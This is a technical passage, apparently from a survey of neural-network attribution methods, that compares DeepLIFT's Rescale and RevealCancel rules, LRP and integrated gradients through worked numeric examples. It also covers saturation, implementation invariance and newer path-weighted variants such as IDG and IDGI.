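*EVO-LRP* (2025) uses an evolutionary search to automate the choice, repeatedly varying the settings and keeping those that score well. Earlier attempts used grid searches, usually over a few values for one type of rule. According to the paper, these searches improved the heatmaps considerably, but what counts as an improvement depends on the metric. A search that rewards clean heatmaps could favour the positive-only rules that lose information about the class.

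*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares the ε-, z⁺-, γ- and αβ-rules on one fixed network, so any difference between the explanations must come from the rule. This is a sensible way to choose a rule for a particular task. But none of the ε-, γ- and z⁺-rules would help with the two-input network, whatever the values of ε and γ, because each multiplies by the activation of h, which is zero.

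## How DeepLIFT restores credit, and where its credit still misleads

In the two-input network, the hidden unit h falls from 1 at (0, 0) to 0 at (1, 1), which raises the output. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) divides credit according to such changes from a reference input, so it can give credit through a ReLU that has switched off.

DeepLIFT repairs the failures described so far, but it has two weaknesses. Its simpler rule, Rescale, can give an input no credit if small changes to that input would not affect the output at any point between the reference and the actual input. DeepLIFT can also assign different credits in two networks that compute the same function.

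### Reference activations and multipliers

DeepLIFT runs the network twice, once on the actual input and once on the reference. A unit's value in the second run is its *reference activation*. If a unit has the value t on the actual input and the reference activation t⁰, the change to explain is Δt = t − t⁰. Shrikumar and colleagues require the contributions C(xᵢ, t) of the units feeding t to add up to this change:

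Σᵢ C(xᵢ, t) = Δt

At the network's output this is completeness, but DeepLIFT imposes the same requirement on every hidden unit.

The *multiplier* of x on t is the contribution of x divided by the change in x:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

A multiplier resembles a derivative, except that the changes are finite. It can therefore be non-zero where the derivative is zero.

Multipliers combine across layers by a chain rule. If the inputs xᵢ feed hidden units yⱼ, which feed an output z, then

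m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z)

Under this definition, the inputs' credits add up to Δz, because multiplying m(xᵢ, yⱼ) by Δxᵢ and summing over the inputs gives Δyⱼ, and multiplying m(yⱼ, z) by Δyⱼ and summing over the hidden units gives Δz. DeepLIFT can therefore work backwards from the output one layer at a time, as backpropagation does, and find the credits of all the inputs in a single pass.

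### The Linear and Rescale rules

The chain rule needs a multiplier for each step inside a unit. For a weighted sum z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, the bias is the same in both runs and cancels, so Δz = Σ wᵢΔxᵢ. The *Linear rule* therefore uses the weight wᵢ as the multiplier. DeepLIFT never gives credit to a bias, although biases affect the inputs' credit by changing the reference activations.

A nonlinear function such as a ReLU has only one input, the weighted sum z, so z must receive the whole change in the unit's output y. The *Rescale rule* sets the multiplier to the ratio of the two changes:

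m(z, y) = Δy / Δz

When z is very close to its reference value, Shrikumar and colleagues use the derivative instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

The two-input network shows the rules at work, with (0, 0) as the reference:

| Quantity | At (0, 0) | At (1, 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 − i₁ − i₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from either input to z is −1. From z to h it is (−1)/(−2) = ½, and from h to y it is −1. The product of the three is ½, and each input changed by 1, so each receives a credit of ½. The credits add up to the change of 1 in the output. An unconnected third input would have a weight of zero and receive no credit, whereas LRP with the bias divided equally would give it some.

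DeepLIFT also corrects the earlier one-input examples. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, x receives 1. In ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, the multiplier is 0.1/10.1, so x receives 0.1 rather than 10.1, and its credit rises smoothly from zero as x passes 10. For tanh(x + 5) at x = 0.1, x receives the actual change in the output, about 0.000016, where LRP gave 0.02. Completeness requires a single input to receive the whole change in the output, so the difficult cases all involve at least two inputs.

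Ancona and colleagues show how close the Rescale rule is to LRP. For a nonlinear unit with function φ, LRP uses the ratio φ(z)/z, while Rescale uses (φ(z) − φ(z⁰))/(z − z⁰). The two are equal when z⁰ and φ(z⁰) are both zero, which is true throughout a network if it has no biases, its nonlinear functions are zero at zero and the reference is all zeros. In a ReLU network without biases, DeepLIFT with a zero reference therefore reduces to gradient × input.

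### Inputs of different sizes

If i₁ rises to 3 while i₂ stays at 1, the output is still 1, but z falls from its reference value of 1 to −3. The multiplier from z to h is then (−1)/(−4) = ¼, so Rescale credits i₁ with 0.75 and i₂ with 0.25.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, instead gives each input 0.5. It changes the inputs one at a time from their reference values to their actual values, and averages each input's effect on y over all possible orders. Whichever input changes first raises y from 0 to 1 and the other then adds nothing, so each input's effect is 1 in one order and 0 in the other.

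Rescale divides credit in proportion to each input's contribution to z, whereas the Shapley value depends on how much the output changes when each input is added. At (99, 1), Rescale gives i₂ only 0.01, although i₂ alone would have produced the same output. This would mislead a reader who wanted to know which inputs were sufficient. But if i₁ and i₂ were quantities of the same substance, the reader might want credit divided by amount.

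Shrikumar and colleagues, following earlier work by Lundberg and Lee, describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of the Shapley values. Speed matters because exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features and 10,000! possible orders, and that even one order requires 10,000 runs of the network. The approximation's accuracy varies, and in the two-input network it is exact at (1, 1) but poor at (99, 1).

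### An input that is flat all the way from the reference

A more serious failure occurs with the minimum of two numbers. Shrikumar and colleagues build it from one ReLU:

o = min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

At (3, 1), the ReLU's input and output are both 2, so o = 3 − 2 = 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, every reference activation is 0 and the ReLU's multiplier is 2/2 = 1. i₁ contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. The weights from i₂ to the ReLU and from the ReLU to the output are both −1, so i₂ contributes 1 × (−1) × (−1) = 1.

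Rescale thus gives i₂ all the credit, although the output would be 0 if i₁ were 0. The output is again saturated, but only in i₁. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), i₁ is three times as large as i₂, so the minimum equals i₂ and its derivative with respect to i₁ is zero at every point after the start. In the two-input network, a finite step from the reference included the slope leading up to the plateau, but here i₁ has no effect anywhere along the line, and the ReLU's ratio of 1 is the same as its derivative. Gradient × input and integrated gradients also give all the credit to i₂.

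Occlusion, which failed when either input was enough, has the opposite problem when both are necessary. Removing either input reduces the output to 0, so each gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to 2 for an output of 1.

Rescale's credits for the minimum also jump. At (3, 2.99), i₂ receives 2.99 and i₁ receives 0. At (3, 3.01), i₁ receives 3 and i₂ receives 0. Increasing i₂ by 0.02 transfers all the credit to i₁, while the output rises by only 0.01. Measuring changes from a reference removed the jump in ReLU(x − 10), but credits can still jump where large contributions cancel.

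Researchers disagree about whether giving all the credit to one input is an error. Shrikumar and colleagues call it misleading because it hides the relevance of the other input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the same function at (1, 3) and say that choosing between the Shapley value's equal split and integrated gradients' single credit "seems somewhat subjective". The smaller input alone determines how large the output is, and the larger one could fall somewhat without changing it. But DeepLIFT is meant to explain why the output differs from its value at the reference, and both inputs had to rise to produce that difference, so giving i₁ zero credit is hard to defend.

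### The RevealCancel rule

Shrikumar and colleagues' remedy, the *RevealCancel rule*, treats positive and negative contributions separately. At each nonlinear unit, it divides the change in the weighted sum z into a positive part Δz⁺ and a negative part Δz⁻. It then measures the effect of the positive part twice, once without the negative part and once with it, and takes the average:

Δy⁺ = ½[φ(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − φ(z⁰)] + ½[φ(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − φ(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

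The formula for Δy⁻ is the same with the two parts exchanged. The contributions Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ are the Shapley values of the two parts, since the parts can be added in only two orders. Each part has its own multiplier, Δy⁺/Δz⁺ or Δy⁻/Δz⁻.

In the minimum at (3, 1), the ReLU receives a positive contribution of 3 from i₁ and a negative contribution of −1 from i₂:

Δy⁺ = ½(3 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2.5

Δy⁻ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 3) = −0.5

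The output subtracts the ReLU, so the first input receives 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and the second receives 0.5. In general, each input receives half the minimum, so the credits no longer jump when one input overtakes the other.

RevealCancel improves on Rescale by comparing combinations of inputs off the straight line from the reference to the actual input. One of these is the positive part without the negative part, here i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 0. The derivative with respect to i₁ was zero everywhere on the line, so the rule could give i₁ credit only by using points off the line.

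RevealCancel matches the Shapley value in this example, but not in general, because it separates the contributions into only two groups and divides credit within each group in proportion to size. In the two-input network at (3, 1), both inputs lower z, so they fall into the same group, and RevealCancel gives them 0.75 and 0.25, as Rescale does.

Many people who use DeepLIFT do not have the RevealCancel rule. The README of Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the original software, lists three alternative implementations, DeepSHAP, DeepExplain and Captum, and says that none of them supports RevealCancel because it is hard to implement by replacing the gradient of individual operations, as these libraries do. Captum's *deep lift* page also says that its version supports only Rescale. An explanation labelled "DeepLIFT" may therefore miss one of the inputs to a minimum, even though the method's main paper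 offers a remedy.

### Cancelled evidence

The two rules also disagree about units that never switch on. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, give the example of a unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack:

y = ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ = 1 means that the patient has chest pain, and x₂ = 1 means that the pain gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a heart attack less likely. When both are 1, the weighted sum is −0.1 and the output is 0, the same as at the reference (0, 0), so Rescale gives both symptoms zero credit. RevealCancel gives 0.45 to the chest pain and −0.45 to the other symptom, showing that they cancelled out.

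Dejl and colleagues report that, on average, 49% of the units in their multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) took part in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. They count Rescale among these methods. This suggests that cancellation is common in such networks, but the figure covers individual units and does not measure the error in the input features' final credits.

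They also say that RevealCancel underestimates the effect of cancelling features. By their definition, a method underreports a conflict when it gives a feature a smaller score than the amount the other feature cancelled, which is 0.9 in this example. The Shapley values are also 0.45 and −0.45, so they would fail the same test. The objection is therefore partly to averaging over orders, so a more accurate approximation of the Shapley values would not answer it.

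*CAFE* (2023) gives a harder example, a network for XNOR, which equals 1 when two binary inputs agree and 0 when they differ. All the existing methods in the comparison, including both DeepLIFT rules, gave both inputs zero. XNOR equals 1 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a complete method's scores for a change from one point to the other must sum to zero. The Shapley values are also zero, because each input lowers the output by 1 if it changes first and raises it by 1 if it changes second. The paper's own attribution method, also called CAFE, keeps positive and negative influences separate. It shows both effects, which no single number per feature can do, by giving each input two scores, +1 and −1.

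RevealCancel's sensitivity to cancelled evidence can be a drawback. Shrikumar and colleagues say they might prefer Rescale for a unit with a threshold if anything below the threshold is noise. For example, a unit that detects a DNA pattern may receive weak positive and negative contributions from sequences without it. If the unit stays off, Rescale gives no credit through it, whereas RevealCancel may give positive credit to some letters and negative credit to others. Kundaje Lab's software therefore defaults, for genomics, to Rescale in the convolutional layers, which detect patterns, and RevealCancel in the fully connected layers, which combine them.

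This is a reasonable compromise, but DeepLIFT's rules do not determine whether cancelled contributions are evidence or noise. The user must judge this layer by layer, and a wrong choice can hide a relevant feature or add noise to the heatmap.

### Gates and maxima

The Linear and Rescale rules cover weighted sums and functions of a single input. Recurrent networks also multiply units together, because a gate scales another unit's value. Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 paper leaves open how to apply DeepLIFT to such networks.

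Ancona and colleagues show the difficulty with the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At (3, 1), the two factors are 2 and 1, so the output is 2. With (0, 0) as the reference, Rescale gives multipliers of ⅔ and 1 for the two ReLUs. If the method uses the ordinary gradient for the product, the first factor has a multiplier of 1 and the second has 2. The credits are 3 · ⅔ · 1 = 2 for x₁ and 1 · 1 · 2 = 2 for x₂. They add up to 4, twice the change in the output, so completeness fails.

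The 2016 version of DeepLIFT had a rule that prevents this. For a product of a and b, Shrikumar and colleagues proposed multiplying the change in a by the average of b's reference and actual values, and the change in b by the corresponding average for a. In the example, these averages are ½ and 1, so each input receives a credit of 1 and the total is correct. These credits are also the Shapley values of the two factors.

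Software packages handle products differently. According to Kundaje Lab, DeepExplain uses the ordinary gradient, while DeepSHAP uses a rule based on Shapley values that preserves completeness. A third approach, which Poerner and colleagues used on language tasks, treats the gate as a fixed weight and gives all the credit to the other factor. If ReLU(x₂) were the gate in the example, the other factor and the gate would get credits of 2 and 2 under the first approach, 1 and 1 under the second, and 2 and 0 under the third.

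Max-pooling raises a similar problem when the largest unit at the reference is not the largest at the actual input. Suppose two units have reference values of 0 and 2 and actual values of 3 and 1, so their maximum rises from 2 to 3. The ordinary gradient assigns the first unit a multiplier of 1 and the second 0, so the first gets a credit of 3 for a rise of 1. The 2016 rule uses a multiplier of ⅓ for the first unit, which reduces its credit to 1. The total is then correct, but the second unit still gets no credit, even though the maximum started at its reference value of 2. The Kundaje Lab says that the failure of completeness in max-pooling, where credits don't add up to the change in output, has not been a noticeable problem in practice.

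### Which layer to explain

Classifiers usually end with a sigmoid, for a yes-or-no question, or a softmax, which turns the scores for several classes into probabilities that add up to 1. A score that enters this function is called a *logit*. Shrikumar and colleagues advise explaining the logit rather than the probability, because the probability saturates and completeness then limits the total credit to the change in probability.

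The DeepLIFT paper gives the example o = sigmoid(x₁ + x₂) with a reference of (0, 0), where the output is 0.5. At (50, 0), the output is almost exactly 1, so x₁ receives a credit of 0.5 and x₂ receives 0. At (100, 100), the output is still almost exactly 1 (the paper mistakenly says it is close to 0), and each input receives 0.25. x₁ now contributes twice as much to the logit but receives half the credit, so a reader comparing heatmaps for the two inputs could conclude that x₁ mattered less in the second case. Explaining the logit instead of the output avoids this, with credits of 50 and 0 in the first case and 100 and 100 in the second.

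Kundaje Lab's software follows this advice by default. But the logit can change a lot while the probability barely changes. If the logit rises from 50 to 200, the credits grow fourfold, though the probability is practically the same. Someone who needs to know why a patient's estimated risk went from 50% to nearly 100% still has to divide a change of about 0.5 among the inputs. Using the logit also makes this example easy for gradients, since the logit is x₁ + x₂ and its derivative with respect to each input is 1. Explaining the logit therefore removes saturation in the last unit for every method, but not in the hidden units.

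A softmax needs a further adjustment, because a feature that adds the same amount to every logit has no effect on the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the feature's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class. A feature that adds 5 to each of three logits then gets a credit of 0 for every class, while one that adds 6, 3 and 0 gets credits of 3, 0 and −3.

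The adjusted credits still don't measure effects on the probabilities. An adjusted credit of 0 means only that the feature raised a class's logit by the average amount across the classes. In the last example, the feature's adjusted credit for the second class is 0. If the three logits were equal at the reference and nothing else changed, the probability of the second class would still fall from 0.33 to about 0.05, because the first class's logit would rise much more than the second's.

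### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues' main objection to DeepLIFT concerns implementation invariance. Their counterexample consists of two small networks:

A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Networks A and B give the same output for every input, although A subtracts 1 after the first layer and B subtracts it before. If x₁ is at least 1, the order makes no difference. If x₁ is less than 1, the outer ReLU receives zero or a negative number in both networks, so both return 0.

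At (3, 1) both return 1, and at the reference (0, 0) both return 0. The Rescale rule nevertheless gives them different credits:

| Step | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Inner ReLU for x₁ | rises from 0 to 3, multiplier 1 | rises from 0 to 2, multiplier ⅔ |
| Inner ReLU for x₂ | rises from 0 to 1, multiplier 1 | rises from 0 to 1, multiplier 1 |
| Sum entering the outer ReLU | rises from −1 to 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |
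| Outer ReLU | rises from 0 to 1, multiplier ½ | rises from 0 to 1, multiplier 1 |
| Credit to x₁ | 3 · 1 · ½ = 1.5 | 3 · ⅔ · 1 = 2 |
| Credit to x₂ | −1 · 1 · ½ = −0.5 | −1 · 1 · 1 = −1 |

Both pairs of credits add up to 1, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either. The credits differ because the networks subtract the 1 at different points. A subtracts it where it combines the two inputs, which halves the credit of both. B subtracts it before x₂ enters, which reduces only the credit of x₁.

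Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule. The rule holds for derivatives, so the gradient does not depend on how the network is implemented, but they say the rule fails for ratios of finite changes. However, the inequality they print to show this has a single intermediate quantity h, and the changes in h cancel, so the two sides are equal whenever both are defined. The rule fails for finite ratios only where a unit has several inputs.

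Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) in network B, the inner ReLU for x₁ is off for the first third and on for the rest, so its average slope is ⅔. The sum entering the outer ReLU starts at 0, falls to −⅓ at (1, ⅓), returns to 0 halfway and then rises to 1, so the outer ReLU is on for only the second half. Rescale compares only the two ends of the line, where both the sum and the output have risen from 0 to 1, so it sets the outer ReLU's multiplier to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives ⅔ × 1 = ⅔, but the two ReLUs are on together for only half of the line, so the average derivative of the output with respect to x₁ is ½. In network A, the product of the ratios happens to equal the true average.

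RevealCancel gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, which are also the Shapley values. It passes this test, but it is not invariant in general. For the minimum at (3, 1), suppose we add a linear unit that computes i₁ − i₂ and passes it to the ReLU, which leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. The Linear rule sorts contributions by the sign of each unit's total change. The ReLU now has only one unit feeding it, with a total change of 2, so it receives a positive part of 2 and no negative part. RevealCancel then gives i₁ a credit of 0 and i₂ a credit of 1, the same as Rescale.

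### The figures for LRP

At (3, 1), every ReLU in both networks is on and the derivatives are 1 and −1, so gradient × input is 3 and −1 for both networks. LRP's basic rule with biases in the denominators gives the same result if ε is negligible. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives the two networks different attributions, which is wrong for this rule.

The figures do differ when the biases are left out. In network A, the outer ReLU has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 3 and −1. These add up to 2, so x₁ receives 3/2 = 1.5 and x₂ receives −0.5. In network B, the contributions are 2 and −1, which add up to 1, so x₁ receives 2 and x₂ receives −1. These are exactly Rescale's credits. The counterexample is therefore valid for the version of LRP that leaves out the biases, but not for the version equivalent to gradient × input.

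*Gradients of Counterfactuals* had already made the same criticism of DeepLIFT and LRP with another pair of equivalent networks, at the input (1, 1). LRP can also violate implementation invariance in other ways, as the clipped unit in the previous section showed. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) demonstrates this for the z⁺-rule by adding a linear layer to VGG19, an image classifier, in a test where some regions of the input have no connection to the output being explained. The new layer gives those regions positive and negative contributions that cancel, so the output does not change. But the z⁺-rule follows only the positive contributions, so nearly all the credit moves to the disconnected regions.

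### Whether explanations should depend on the implementation

The argument for invariance starts from the purpose of attribution, which Sundararajan and colleagues describe as assigning credit or blame for the output to the input features. This definition does not mention the network's internal structure. They add that training from different random starting points can produce different weights for the same function, and that it would be undesirable for the explanation to change as a result. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) similarly warns that without invariance, attributions may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure rather than its decisions.

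One possible reply is that the structure sometimes matters. Someone who studies how a network works may want an explanation to distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same output. Dejl and colleagues' approach partly fits this view, since they define some conflicts at the level of individual units. They argue that a single list of scores often cannot capture every conflict between the inputs and the output, and that a method that captures conflicts inside each unit is more likely to reflect them in its final scores.

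The two-input network is perhaps the best example in support of this reply. For nonnegative inputs, limiting each to a maximum of 1 before adding them never changes the output. At (3, 1), the limited values are 1 and 1, so both DeepLIFT rules give each input 0.5. In the original network, both rules give 0.75 and 0.25. Each pair fairly describes its own network, because the modified network discards the excess in i₁ before adding the inputs, while the original carries it as far as the hidden unit.

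But a reader who sees only the credits, 0.75 and 0.25, cannot tell where the network saturates. The same numbers could come from a network in which i₁ really had three times as much influence. The reader also cannot tell whether a change in credit results from the network's structure or from its behaviour.

Subtracting network B from network A gives a network that returns 0 for every input, so neither x₁ nor x₂ affects its output. Yet at (3, 1) the Rescale rule gives x₁ a credit of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and x₂ a credit of −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. This violates Sensitivity(b), which requires zero credit for variables that have no effect. An account of the mechanism could reasonably say that the network computes two quantities that cancel, but not that x₂ raised the output and x₁ lowered it.

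It is less certain how often this matters in practice. Two separately trained networks rarely compute exactly the same function, so differences between their heatmaps usually have other causes as well. Ancona and colleagues found that Rescale usually approximated integrated gradients well, especially in simple models. Integrated gradients gives the same credits to any two networks that compute the same function, so failures as large as the one in A − B may be unusual. But dependence on the implementation is still a fault if the aim is to say which input features influenced the output. Someone who wants to understand the mechanism would learn more from credits for the hidden units, which would show directly that A and B subtract the 1 in different places.

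## Integrated gradients and flat stretches along the path

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input. It gives credit in flat regions and, unlike DeepLIFT, doesn't depend on how the network is implemented. A long plateau still causes two problems. The average is estimated from a limited number of points, and too few of them may fall on the slope leading up to the plateau. Small gradients from the flat part can also add up until they outweigh those from the slope. Later methods try to fix the second problem by giving the flat part less weight, but each loses at least one of the guarantees of integrated gradients.

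### Scaling inputs down

The method grew out of a problem with gradients that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan describe in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. The Inception network classified an image as a reflex camera with a probability of 0.994, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.997, so the classification did not require them.

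They suspected saturation and tested for it by scaling the brightness of thirty random images, with α as the fraction of full brightness. As α increased, the probability of the top class levelled off for every image, and for most it did so by α = 0.2. The scores entering the final softmax and the activations in the hidden layers also levelled off, so the softmax was not the only cause. In the deepest layer they plotted, the activations for any α above 0.6 pointed in almost the same direction as those for the full-brightness image.

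Two other networks behaved similarly. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, the flat part was short, roughly from α = 0.9 to 1. In a language model, scaling the vectors that represent the preceding words produced curves that were nearly all flat around α = 1. For example, the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". The gradient for "more" was −0.0009, while integrated gradients gave it 0.66.

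These tests follow a single line through each input, so they show that the network had stopped responding to overall brightness, but not that it was flat in every direction. A pixel can still have a sizeable gradient on the plateau if other pixels cancel its effect.

### From gradients along a line to an integral

At low brightness, the gradients for the camera image were much larger and picked out the camera itself. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan therefore added up the gradients over the whole range of α. With a general reference x′, the credit for feature i is

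aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let G(α) be the output at the point x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule,

G′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

with the gradient taken at that point. Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the credits. Integrating the left-hand side gives G(1) − G(0), which is F(x) − F(x′).

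For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, integrated gradients gives x an attribution of 1, the same as occlusion. For the two-input network at (1, 1), where occlusion failed, integrated gradients moves both inputs together. The output rises over the first half of the line, and each input receives ½.

Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance because its credits depend only on the function's gradient. At (3, 1), for example, it assigns credits of 1.5 and −0.5 for both network A and network B.

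The guarantee that equivalent formulas get the same attributions can fail if the line runs along a fold in the function, where the gradient is undefined. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) does this for min(i₁, i₂). Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so the formula i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂) gives all the credit to i₁, while the equivalent i₂ − ReLU(i₂ − i₁) gives it all to i₂. Real inputs will rarely meet this condition exactly. Away from the fold, integrated gradients gives the same attributions for both formulas but, like the Rescale rule, still gives the smaller input all the credit.

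Any other smooth path from the reference to the input would also give complete credits. Sundararajan and colleagues call methods of this kind *path methods*. According to a theorem they cite from the economics of cost sharing, only path methods, or averages of them, always satisfy all four of completeness, implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b) and *linearity*. Linearity means that if one network's output is a weighted sum of two others, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs. The theorem helps in judging the repairs below, since any method outside this family must lack at least one of the four properties.

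### Too few steps

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m points. Sundararajan and colleagues use the gradient at the end of each step, at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. On a curve that levels off, the slope at the end of a step is lower than the average slope over the step, so the sum is too small.

The function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034.

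| Steps | Credit to x | Share of the change missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.87 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.94 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 0.985 | 0.8% |

With one step, the method is gradient × input. With ten steps, it still misses almost a quarter of the credit because of saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total to within 5% of the correct value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step improves accuracy with little extra computation. For this function, ten midpoints give 0.983, which is closer to the correct value than the result from a hundred endpoints.

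"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" advises users to compare the sum of the credits with F(x) − F(x′) and add steps if the two disagree. This check is useful, but it can miss errors that cancel across features. Suppose F = exp(−5x₂) − exp(−5x₁), with both inputs rising from 0 to 1. The true credits are 0.993 for x₁ and −0.993 for x₂. Ten steps give 0.77 and −0.77, which add up to the correct total of 0 even though both are 23% too small. Doubling the number of steps and checking whether the individual credits change would catch this error.

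### Gradients from the flat part

Using more steps does not solve the second problem, because it concerns the exact integral. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how much of the attribution comes from the part of the line where the output hardly changes. For each image, they found the first point α* at which the output had completed 90% of its change. They computed integrated gradients separately for the stretches before α* (Left IG) and after it (Right IG), which add up to the usual attribution.

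They explained the logit of the labelled class for three image classifiers, using an all-zero reference and 200 steps. The norm ratios and similarities are averages over 2,500 ImageNet images.

| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average α* | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of Right IG divided by size of Left IG | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Cosine similarity of Left IG and the full attribution | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
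| Cosine similarity of Right IG and the full attribution | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

By completeness, the credits in Right IG add up to only 10% of the change in output. Yet its vector magnitude was about twice that of Left IG, and the full heatmap looked more like Right IG than Left IG. Even with the split at 99% of the change, Right IG remained larger on Inception-v3 and slightly larger on ResNet-50.

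Large credits can have a small total because they cancel. Consider

F = min(5x₁, 1) + 2x₂ − 2x₃

with a reference of zeros and the input (1, 1, 1). Along the line, the output reaches 1 at α = 0.2 and stays there. Only x₁ produces this rise, since x₂ and x₃ offset each other exactly. But x₂ and x₃ have gradients of 2 and −2 all the way along, so integrated gradients gives the three inputs 1, 2 and −2. The last two collect 80% of their credit in the flat part and would stand out more than x₁ on a heatmap.

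Those credits are right in this example, because setting x₂ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to −1, a bigger drop than setting x₁ to 0 would cause. Where the output is flat along the line, the features still have effects, but they cancel. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether gradients from the flat part are noise.

Miglani and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, they removed pixels starting with the highest-ranked, then repeated the process starting with the lowest-ranked, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. On Inception-v3, Left IG scored 0.284, the full attribution 0.249 and Right IG 0.157, and the order was the same on the other two networks. In the second test, they added small random changes to the image, and Left IG changed the least.

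This is good evidence that the flat part adds noise in image classifiers, though dropping it gave only a moderate improvement of 11% to 17% on the first test. Right IG still ranked pixels better than chance, so the flat part holds some information.

The noise also depends on which output is explained. Explaining the logit, as the DeepLIFT papers recommend, does not scale down the gradients on the plateau. Explaining the probability p multiplies the gradient of the class's own logit by p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 but reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. This factor can therefore suppress the noise only if the probability levels off near 0 or 1.

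### Weighting the path towards the change

Left IG is a crude repair, since it keeps everything before α* and drops everything after it. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, replaced the cut-off with a continuous weight. Their method, IDG, multiplies the gradient at each point by G′(α), the rate at which the output is changing there:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ · G′(α) dα

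They also concentrate the sample points where the output changes fastest. In one example, 31 of 50 points fell in the first fifth of the line.

In tests on three classifiers and 5,000 ImageNet images, IDG beat integrated gradients, Left IG and two methods with curved paths in all twelve comparisons. In a ResNet-101 test that restored pixels to a blurred image in order of credit, IDG scored 0.592, Left IG 0.535 and integrated gradients 0.498. In a separate test of IDG's two components, the better sampling alone raised the score of integrated gradients from 0.513 to 0.532, the weights alone raised it to 0.546, and both together raised it to 0.586.

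Sampling the path unevenly affects only the accuracy of the estimate if each gradient is weighted by the width of its step, but if all gradients count equally, it also gives more weight to the parts of the path with more points. For example, f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. With ten points spaced so that the output rises by the same amount between them, the credit for x is 0.81 when gradients are weighted by step width and 2.27 when they count equally.

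Walker and colleagues say that IDG keeps the guarantees of integrated gradients, including completeness, if the output never falls along the line. The formula does not support this. The credits add up to ∫ G′(α)² dα, which is 2.5 for the same function. Their proof changes the variable of integration from α to the output, but omits the rate at which each feature changes with the output, which a path integral needs. The total also can't be negative, so if F = −x and x rises from 0 to 1, x receives +1 for lowering the output by 1. Their assumption excludes this last case, but users can still encounter it.

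Dividing every credit by the same number could restore the total without changing how a heatmap looks. Linearity would still fail, because the weights depend on the network's output.

In *IDGI*, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) take the actual change in output at each step along the path and divide it among the features in proportion to their squared gradients. This keeps completeness, and a step on which the output does not change adds nothing to the attributions. They acknowledge that the method gives up linearity.

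Squaring the gradients also removes their signs, which matters more to a reader because every feature's credit then takes the sign of the change in output. In the linear model F = 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), IDGI credits x₁ with 0.8 and x₂ with 0.2, although x₂ lowered the output. The usual products of weight and value are 2 and −1. The formula also ignores how much each feature has changed. In F = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 0), both inputs receive ½, even though x₂ stayed at its reference value.

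### Newer versions

*Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah, 2025) lets the user choose any weight along the path and applies the method to brain scans. A weight fixed in advance preserves linearity and implementation invariance, but *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) shows that in general it breaks completeness. With a weight w(α), the credits fall short of the full change in the model's output by ∫ (1 − w(α)) · G′(α) dα, where G(α) is the output at point α on the path.

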